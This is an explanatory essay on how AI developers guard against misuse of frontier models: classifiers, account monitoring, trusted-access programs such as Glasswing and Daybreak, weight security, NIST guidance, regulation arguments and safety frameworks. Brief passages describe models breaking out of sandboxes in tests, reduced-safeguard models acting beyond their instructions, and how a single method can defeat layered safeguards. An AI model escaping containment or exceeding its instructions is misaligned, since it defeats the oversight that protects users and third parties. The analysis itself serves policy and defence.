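Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would still leave 10,000 false alarms a day, and a stricter test for flagging requests usually misses more attacks. Adding a second check often works better. If a more careful model reviews only the flagged requests, clears 99 percent of the innocent ones and keeps 90 percent of the malicious ones, the service wrongly blocks about 1,000 requests and stops 81 attempts. The service also has to pay for the extra model, and some users have to wait longer.

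An average false-alarm rate doesn't show how unevenly false alarms are distributed. Most customers of such a service would never see one, while a virologist or a security engineer might see several a day. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its classifiers and similar system-level safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. It gave a similar warning about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

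### Monitoring, bans and identity checks

Monitoring an account's history can reveal signs of misuse that may not be visible in a single request. For example, a user may ask for a series of individually harmless steps toward an attack, or keep rewording a request that the model has refused. The developer can then warn the user, restrict the account or close it.

Monitoring often detects misuse after the fact, when the attacker may already have the answer. It also requires the developer to keep and sometimes read its customers' conversations, which a law firm or hospital may not accept. And a banned user can come back with a new account or someone else's. Attackers in one ARTEX campaign stole credentials for commercial models, so banning the accounts would have locked out the victims.

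Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return. They also let a developer give a known security firm answers that it would refuse to a stranger. Users lose some privacy and convenience, and independent researchers without an employer to vouch for them may find it hard to qualify. From a check, the developer learns who opened an account, but little about what that person intends and nothing about who is using the account now. To reduce account theft, OpenAI required individual members of Daybreak, its program for cyber defenders, to sign in with a physical device called a hardware security key from September 2026.

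### How much protection layers add

Suppose a model's refusals, a classifier and an account monitor each miss 10 percent of attempts at misuse. If their failures are independent, about 10 of every 10,000 attempts will get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that one method defeats all three safeguards, and that 5 percent of attempts use it. Each safeguard still misses 10 percent of attempts overall, so it misses about 5.3 percent of those that don't use the method. The share that gets through all three is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or just over 5 percent. That is about 500 attempts out of 10,000, fifty times as many as before, even though each safeguard scores the same when tested alone. If every attacker adopts the method, every attempt gets through.

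Safeguards that examine the same text or learned from the same examples are likely to share weaknesses. An identity check and a classifier have much less in common, so a developer with two classifiers may gain more from adding identity checks than from adding a third classifier. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards separately and together, since a combined system can have weaknesses that don't appear when its parts are tested alone.

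The 0.1 percent chance also applies to each attempt. Someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while someone banned after five has about a 0.5 percent chance. Bans therefore reduce the overall chance of success even when they come too late to stop any particular request.

Adding safeguards increases false alarms. Three safeguards that each wrongly block 1 percent of legitimate requests will together block almost 3 percent, unless they block the same ones.

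### Project Glasswing

A developer can reduce the risk of misuse by limiting who can use a model. In a staged release, it starts with a small group and admits more users as it learns how they use the model and improves its safeguards. Trusted access is a form of staged release in which vetted users get capabilities that the public does not, either temporarily or indefinitely. For example, OpenAI restricted access to its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 over biosecurity concerns, according to R&D World (2026). The largest trusted access programs are for cybersecurity.

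Anthropic launched Project Glasswing that month to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Its launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software access, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

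The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

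Mozilla could fix its own code, but much of the internet runs on open-source software that volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by May 22 it had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Bugs this severe took an average of two weeks to fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they already had more reports than they could handle.

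By November, Anthropic (2026) was publishing counts for each stage of the work on a public dashboard. They cover bugs of every severity that its models had found in open-source software:

| Stage reached by November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| The software's maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
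| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The stages are not strictly sequential, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review. Maintainers had fixed only about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. The May figure was 14 percent, but it covered only the more serious bugs, so the two figures don't show a trend. Thousands of confirmed flaws had not reached maintainers, which Anthropic attributes partly to limited capacity. Users also aren't protected by a released fix until they install it.

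*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, is harsher. It counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, just 15 of them new since early September. More than 1,600 findings were duplicates. But VulnCheck also traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, so the true number of fixes may well be higher than 217, though by either count far more flaws have been found than fixed.

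VulnCheck also doubts the quality of the findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Those reports came from a newer Anthropic service that leaves the checking to maintainers, so they don't directly contradict the outside firms' 94 percent confirmation rate. The reports show how much work the firms had saved maintainers by checking findings first.

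Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities VulnCheck counted. VulnCheck's inference from this that the danger was overstated is weak, because the number would also be low if the program had worked as hoped and defenders had found the flaws before attackers did.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputed the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. There is good reason to withhold details before a fix exists, and software companies conventionally wait about 90 days before publishing a flaw. Anthropic's ledger now partly addresses the objection by listing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can later check against the published details. A match can show that Anthropic had the finding by the time it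 published the fingerprint, but not whether another model could have found it too.

### Who had to wait for Mythos

The first organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos were mostly large and American. In April, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs said they had access, and sources said Bank of America and Citigroup did too. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access. Some banks without it asked whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage, according to CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said everyone was trying to get access, but he thought it right to limit it for now.

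Smaller institutions that were granted access still had to afford the model, which cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, five times as much as Anthropic's best widely available model. Some small banks also lacked the computing power to use it. Larger banks passed on some of what they learned, as Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) describes.

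Public agencies also waited for access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body with access. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) got full access only around June 10, two months after the launch, and still had no clear guidance from the White House a week later, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). It is hard to justify leaving the country's main civilian cyber defense agency out of a program to protect critical systems for so long.

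*Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, attributes Europe's absence to Anthropic's fear of European fines and Washington's declining trust in its allies. Anthropic's own account cites safeguards and how many people depend on an organization's software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

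That criterion is sensible when places are scarce, but it leaves out town water utilities and small hospitals, which may be easier to attack. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools. It also expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and acknowledged that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no one else who did. Later that month the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, in a dispute over the safeguards on one of them, Fable 5.

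### Daybreak and the restrictions on Astra

OpenAI has given more defenders access to its models, at different levels. An earlier program, Trusted Access for Cyber, grew from a limited pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. In August 2026, OpenAI split Daybreak access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the usual system-level safeguards on cyber requests. Daybreak Red offers models specially trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, to people authorized to test systems by attacking them.

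OpenAI tested both tiers on advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. Blue made almost no difference on these requests because it removes the outer safeguards but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. It may still help a good deal with more routine defensive work, which the test did not cover.

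Red's vetting matters because, as the same figures show, someone who gets in under false pretenses or takes over a member's account has a model that refuses very little. To prevent this, OpenAI relies on identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and signed legal statements. It also warns that models with reduced safeguards may act beyond their instructions, and advises members to run them in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its November model was less likely to break out of such environments in controlled tests.

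OpenAI planned to offer its Astra model broadly, but to open advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers and then to members of Daybreak Blue, according to its *Path to Astra*. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced capabilities at first.

Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public, including abilities unrelated to hacking, so its safeguards did not have to withstand misuse attempts by millions of users. OpenAI let ordinary users benefit from Astra sooner, but the public version uses the same model as the restricted one and relies on refusals and filters to block the restricted features, which public users could access if those safeguards failed.

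### Protection against theft

Someone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without the classifiers, account monitoring and identity checks. Of the safeguards, only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that surprisingly little further training can undo them.

Developers have to protect a model's weights from theft before release, and even before they know exactly what the model can do. Typical measures include encrypting the weights, limiting which employees can access them, and watching for large transfers out of the data center. Customers hardly notice these measures, but the developer's researchers work more slowly when fewer of them can handle the model directly. The hardest thieves to stop are insiders with legitimate access and state intelligence services that can work at it for years.

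Such security does not stop people from misusing the model through an ordinary account. It also has to protect what the model produces, because a store of thousands of confirmed but unpatched vulnerabilities, like the one Anthropic had accumulated by November, would itself be worth stealing.

### What only deployers and inference providers can do

A developer often cannot see who is using its model. If a security company builds a product on the model, the developer may see one business account sending many requests, while the security company knows which customer sent each request and which network that customer owns. Only the security company, as the deployer, can check that a hospital's engineer has permission to test the hospital's server, or close one customer's account without cutting off the others.

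The deployer also decides what the model can access and do. A deployer can offer a tool that reads code but cannot run it, or one that tests only the addresses listed in a signed contract. These restrictions hold even when the model misjudges a request. They give the user less flexibility, and a careless or dishonest deployer can leave them out.

OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a program that builds its cyber models into security companies' existing products and services to reach more defenders. Small organizations may get help this way without going through vetting themselves, but OpenAI then depends on its partners to know their customers.

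Inference providers matter most for open-weight models, because only the business running a copy can cut off a customer who abuses it. When the developer of a closed model rents computers from a cloud company, that company guards the machines that hold the weights, so the developer cannot secure the model alone.

### NIST's draft guidance

NIST's draft guide to misuse risk, known as AI 800-1, arranges a developer's work under seven objectives:

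1. Identify how people might misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage that risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, where necessary.
4. Measure the risk of deploying it.
5. Reduce the risk before deployment.
6. Monitor for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the developer manages misuse risk.

The third objective, which concerns theft, comes before measurement, which makes sense because a theft is irreversible. NIST treats the process as iterative, so a developer that discovers a new form of misuse after release should revisit its earlier assessment. The guide also asks platforms that host models, and app stores that distribute products built on them, to adopt terms of service that reduce misuse and to monitor for violations. Outside evaluators can check developers' work, and members of the public can report misuse they find.

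NIST says that following these practices cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model, that some objectives may not be achievable with current science, and that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions. The shortage of such techniques is a serious problem for every safeguard discussed here, because a developer can count the requests its model refused in a test much more easily than the attacks it prevented.

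NIST issued the text for comment in January 2025 as a second public draft. The authorities it cites include Executive Order 14110, which was revoked that month, and the National AI Initiative Act, which remained in place because a president cannot revoke a statute.

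## The argument for government engagement

NIST's guide is only advice, so each developer decides how much to spend on preventing misuse. People who want governments to deal with developers over misuse usually argue from some version of four premises:

1. Most of the harm from misuse falls on third parties, so a developer gains less from a safeguard than society does.
2. Competition punishes a developer that delays a release to make it safer.
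3. Developers know their models, while governments hold classified knowledge of weapons and adversaries, so neither can assess the danger alone.
4. Only a state can compel a developer, punish it or warn a whole sector.

A person can accept some of these premises and reject others, and they support different policies.

### Harm to third parties

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose that misuse of a new model will cause an expected $100 million of harm, mostly to organizations whose networks attackers break into. The developer would bear 5 percent of this through lawsuits and lost business. Spending $20 million on safeguards would prevent all of the harm and leave society $80 million better off. But it would save the developer only $5 million, so the developer does better by doing nothing. The safeguards would save it money only if it bore more than 20 percent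 of the harm.

The same developer would still buy cheap safeguards. If a $2 million classifier removes $60 million of the expected harm, the developer buys it because its own expected losses fall by $3 million. It would not spend another $10 million to remove the remaining $40 million, because its own share of that harm is only $2 million. A company can therefore have many safeguards and still underspend, which makes the premise hard to check from outside.

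The 5 percent is invented, and sceptics can reasonably say that the true share is higher. A developer whose model helped someone shut down a hospital might lose far more in customers, staff and political goodwill than in any lawsuit. If those losses came to a quarter of the harm, the developer would buy the $20 million safeguards without government prompting.

Self-driving cars provide some evidence for this view. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares four companies and finds that the safer ones tended to do better commercially. Waymo, which deployed its cars conservatively, led the field in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise was about to close and Uber had sold its self-driving unit. But the paper attributes much of Cruise's decline to the loss of its license, so regulation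 contributed to this outcome along with market pressure.

A cyberattack is also much harder to trace to a model than a car crash is to a manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where harm is hard to attribute to a particular product and where, they suggest, market forces did not do enough. Misuse of AI models seems similarly hard to attribute. A company hit by ransomware may never learn whether the attackers used a model, let alone whose. Some customers may even prefer weaker safeguards. False alarms annoy legitimate users, and attackers using ARTEX chose models that rarely refused.

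Even if customers reward safety, the developer might not receive that reward. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one company provides a model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally led the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The model provider, however, could invest too little because it was not fully paid for the benefits of its safety work. This result is theoretical, but it gives a reason to expect developers to underspend on safety more than deployers do.

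### Competition between developers

Now suppose that two developers have similar models almost ready. Each can release its model now or wait three months to strengthen the safeguards. The table gives their profits, again invented, in millions of dollars:

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 10, B earns 70 |
| **A releases now** | A earns 70, B earns 10 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

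If B waits, A earns 70 by releasing now and 50 by waiting. If B releases now, A earns 40 by releasing too and 10 by waiting. A therefore releases now whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each earns 40, although each would have earned 50 if both had waited. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI: a developer that accelerates while its rivals hold back may capture the whole market, and one that holds back while they accelerate may lose its place permanently.

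A penalty of more than $30 million for releasing without the safeguards would end the race, because waiting would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. With a penalty between $20 million and $30 million, each developer would wait only if it expected the other to wait too. If each early release added $100 million of expected harm, making the developer bear another 30 percent of that harm would have the same effect as a $30 million fine.

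The race could also end if customers were more patient. If releasing alone earned only $45 million, and waiting alone still earned $42 million, neither developer would gain by rushing. The second premise therefore depends on how much being first is worth, which probably varies a good deal between a chatbot subscription and a long contract with a bank.

In some races, the developers themselves do better than if they had all held back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which each player chooses a safe or an unsafe option in every round. If both choose the safe option, they get 1 point each for that round, and if both choose the unsafe option, they get 2 each. If only one chooses the unsafe option, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. On these payoffs alone, both players prefer racing to mutual restraint.

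Over the whole game, however, unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who always choose the safe option can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. They would therefore do better by both playing safe when the risk exceeds about 13 percent. Below that level, they have no reason to agree on restraint, even if their race endangers everyone else, so any pressure to slow down would have to come from outside.

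A large enough shared danger can make developers hold back on their own. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms facing a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. In one arrangement, the trailing firm always races, while the leader stops a chosen distance beyond what current safety measures can handle and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Restraint is easier to sustain if the firms also bear some of society's losses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes Fudenberg and Koh's findings that, for two such firms, perpetual racing is sustainable when the risk is low but not when it is high, and that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain.

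Most misuse would not end either developer's profits in this way. If criminals used a model to lock a hospital out of its records, both developers would still be in business. Self-preservation should therefore restrain the developers less than it would if they feared a disaster that would destroy them too.

Developers do sometimes wait. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that leaders of rival companies soon expressed support. Amodei's proposal covered much more than misuse, but it suggests that developers feel the pressure the table describes. A company that could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage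 would have less reason to ask its rivals to join it.

### The nuclear classifier

The third premise doesn't depend on developers being greedy or in a hurry. Even a developer determined to prevent misuse may not know which questions would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and the officials who do know cannot simply give it a list.

Anthropic began working on this problem in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA experts tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

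Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company and the NNSA built a classifier to detect worrying conversations after a year of testing. The NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish weapons development from nuclear power, medicine and policy, at a security classification that let Anthropic's staff use it, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic could not show officials its customers' conversations, so it generated artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. They repeated the process to improve the classifier's precision.

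In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the tests used more than 300 prompts.

The absence of false alarms is limited evidence that the classifier rarely flags harmless conversations. All the errors must have been missed weapons queries, so the percentages imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were weapons queries and only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a 9 percent chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

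When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of its real traffic, it produced some false alarms. Events in the Middle East had prompted people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. Anthropic's example of a correct detection involved prompts from its own testers, who had made them deliberately worrying without knowing that the classifier was running. That is a fair test of the classifier, but it provides no evidence about how many real weapon-builders it has stopped.

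Neither organization could easily have built the classifier alone, because the NNSA had no access to Claude's traffic and Anthropic had no authoritative way to tell a dangerous question from a physics student's. The work also restricted the public's freedom very little, since nobody had to ban a model or license a company.

Governments have less of a monopoly on knowledge in other fields. Much of what a biologist knows about pathogens is in published papers, and private security firms study hackers. But governments control some networks that nobody else may test. *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*, an Associated Press report carried by NDTV, describes how Anthropic and US intelligence agencies used Mythos to look for flaws in highly secure government systems. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model had broken into almost all of them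 within hours, but an anonymous official said that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours and had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time.

Such cooperation also depends on the two sides staying on good terms. PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reports that the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on February 27, 2026. The company had refused to drop its rules against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. The dispute had nothing to do with whether the nuclear classifier worked, which shows that a safeguard that depends on government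 expertise is vulnerable to unrelated disputes. The breach was not complete, however, and by June the company and the intelligence agencies were cooperating on Mythos.

### What only a state can do

Anthropic offered its nuclear work to other members of the Frontier Model Forum so they could build similar classifiers. A developer that wanted to save money could ignore the offer, and neither Anthropic nor the Forum could fine it or order it to hand over test results.

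A government with the right laws could do both. In June 2026, ten days after the president signed an order for voluntary vetting of new models, the Trump administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected, writing that Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the directive deprived defenders of useful tools. The episode is evidence that a state can compel a developer, but it gives little reassurance that the state will do so at the right time.

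The claim about warnings is weaker. The FBI warned the public about ARTEX, but Amazon reported on the same attackers that day, and security firms regularly publish such alerts. A government's particular advantage is its access to classified intelligence and to reports from victims in many industries. But its power to compel mostly stops at its borders, and many ARTEX users preferred Chinese models.

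### An early full statement

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave one of the first full arguments for regulating frontier models. Its contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The argument is based on the three problems that Schuett and colleagues later raised with NIST: unexpected capabilities, the difficulty of controlling a deployed model, and rapid proliferation.

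A model may acquire an ability suddenly during training, and users may discover other abilities after its release. For example, people found that models solved problems better when told to reason step by step. Regulators who wait until a hospital or a power company uses a model may therefore act too late, because its dangerous abilities are already available to everyone else.

Unexpected abilities also make a deployed model harder to control, since developers cannot guard well against what they don't know about. Proliferation matters because training a frontier model costs a great deal but running one costs much less, so far more people can misuse a model than could build it. When Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week.

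Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation:

- a process for setting safety standards, with experts from outside the industry, that could keep up with the technology
- ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, such as reporting requirements, audits and protection for whistleblowers
- ways to make developers comply, from voluntary certification to fines and, for the most dangerous models, licenses.

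They called self-regulation an important first step but thought it would probably be insufficient. The three problems explain why a well-meaning developer might fail and why regulators would want to examine a model before its release, but they don't show that developers would try less hard than they should. The argument needs the first two premises, about third parties and competition, to show that.

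Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only where evidence suggested a risk of large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they warned that it might overburden developers of 2023 models. They also worried that premature rules would become fixed, that regulation could hinder safety research, and that regulators without enough expertise would come to depend on the companies they supervised.

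The evidence of risk has grown since then, at least in cybersecurity, where models can now take over hardened simulated networks. But harder tests of what models can do will not show whether weaker measures are inadequate.

### Government at the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with part of this argument. They list industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation. They argue that these races happened because companies could pass the costs on to others, and ended when regulation made the companies bear them. But they dispute that AI models are the right thing to regulate. They want rules for each sector that uses AI, and defenses at the places where attackers strike.

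Their argument about misuse starts from the model's lack of context. An attacker might collect public information about a company's employee, write her a persuasive email, and use the password she gives away. A model asked only to write the email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, just as it cannot distinguish a hospital's engineer from a ransomware gang. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the fraud regardless of who wrote the email or which model they used.

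This argument is convincing for deceptive emails, but less so for agents that carry out an attack themselves. When someone uses a closed model to survey a network, break in and steal passwords, the developer's computers process every step, so the developer may be able to see the pattern. The developer is then also present at the point of use, so Narayanan and Kapoor's example doesn't rule out a useful role for developers.

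They also warn that early rules can preserve mistaken ideas about a technology. A law might classify all of insurance as "high-risk", although AI tasks in insurance range from deciding claims to reading scanned forms. It might also make developers responsible for risks that only a deployer can see. The 2023 US definition of a dual-use foundation model, with its threshold of tens of billions of parameters, shows how quickly a rule can start to look arbitrary. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that when experts disagree about the danger, a liberal state should avoid restricting people based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

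The last objection is weaker for misuse that is already happening. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell observes that the essay's argument does not extend to laws on AI's present harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation. The same reasoning should apply to AI-assisted break-ins, which the FBI has documented. It would not yet apply to biological weapons, where the case for rules still depends mainly on forecasts and developers' own judgments.

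A more practical objection is that governments lack speed and skill. NNSA head Brandon Williams said in 2026 that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI and could not keep up if procurement took five to seven years, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. CISA waited two months for full access to Mythos. But UK AISI has built tests that developers and security agencies take seriously, so governments can acquire the skill if they pay for it. Becoming faster may be harder, particularly for legislatures.

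Weak government is also a problem for the alternative. Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues for resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. It admits that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, where the US government has a poor record. A ministry that cannot evaluate a model may not be much better at securing thousands of hospitals and schools.

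The later essay is also clearer about which measures they oppose. They call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Preventing a company from selling a model can have all three features. Voluntary evaluation before release ranks low on this scale, and they say it could give defenders time to prepare if done well. They also support transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

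The two also concede that attackers can adopt a new tool much faster than a large organization. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their belief that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy, but their case about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same abilities. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, likewise opposes relying mainly on keeping dangerous models out of people's hands for more than a couple of years, without rejecting every such measure.

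### From voluntary exchange to compulsion

The four premises can now be matched with the kinds of engagement they support. Each kind also requires an assumption that the premises don't supply:

| Form of engagement | Premises it relies on | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary exchange and testing | Divided knowledge | Each side trusts the other with its secrets |
| Compulsory disclosure | Harm to third parties; divided knowledge; state power | Officials or outsiders can make use of the information |
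| Compulsory safeguards or power to block a release | Harm to third parties; competition; state power | Officials can judge which models and safeguards are adequate, and the rules prevent more harm than they cause |

Voluntary exchange between government and developers is the form of engagement that needs the least justification. The NNSA and Anthropic would have had good reason to build their classifier even if Anthropic had borne all the harm from every misuse of Claude and had no competitors.

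The case for compulsory disclosure also depends on the claim that developers would otherwise reveal too little. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues complain that much of the best information about the automation of AI research stays inside companies. They would let companies publish most of the scientific information voluntarily, and have Congress require disclosure mainly about risk management and incidents. They also propose tests for any intervention, including that it should have few downsides if the feared risks never appear and should not disadvantage more cautious developers. These tests are sensible for rules on misuse too, since a rule that only careful companies obey would make the race worse.

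The case for compulsory safeguards requires the premise that some of the harm falls on third parties. If developers bore all the harm themselves, they would already have reason to pay for any safeguard worth its cost. A developer that cares about third parties might buy the $20 million safeguard to protect them, but a less scrupulous rival could then take its customers. A payoff table can't show how often developers would accept that risk, so the case for compulsion depends heavily on whether companies have kept their voluntary pledges when doing so was costly.

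## Company frameworks and voluntary pledges

Developers have made most of their specific promises about misuse in frontier safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks. The early ones were voluntary, but California, New York and the EU have since passed laws for something similar.

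### How a framework works

A framework is a developer's set of promises to take certain precautions if a model has certain dangerous abilities. The developer first sets capability thresholds, which describe these abilities, such as enabling someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. It then tests its models for them, usually before release and sometimes during training. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must put the matching safeguards in place. If the developer can't do so in time, a halting condition requires it to hold back the release or stop developing the model.

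A model may do badly on a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or left its refusals on, so a promise to test means little unless the developer also promises to try to bring out the model's full ability. A threshold for uplift also needs a baseline. For biological threats, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. These baselines stay fixed, so small gains from one model to the next still count toward the threshold.

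METR compared the texts of the twelve frameworks and counted how many contained each element:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
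| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing for a model's full ability | 7 |

All twelve companies kept a way to change their promises, and four named no conditions under which they would stop developing a model. These counts predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework, which weakened the best-known promise to stop development.

### Astra under OpenAI's framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends which safeguards to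 require.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. On August 6, 2026, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). From then on, it required monitoring whenever anyone at OpenAI ran Astra with tools. Many training and evaluation jobs stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems.

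Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the training data had contained some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack that could run commands on the user's computer once a hardened browser opened a file.

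On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. In the same announcement, it judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, so the release could go ahead with restrictions on advanced cyber work.

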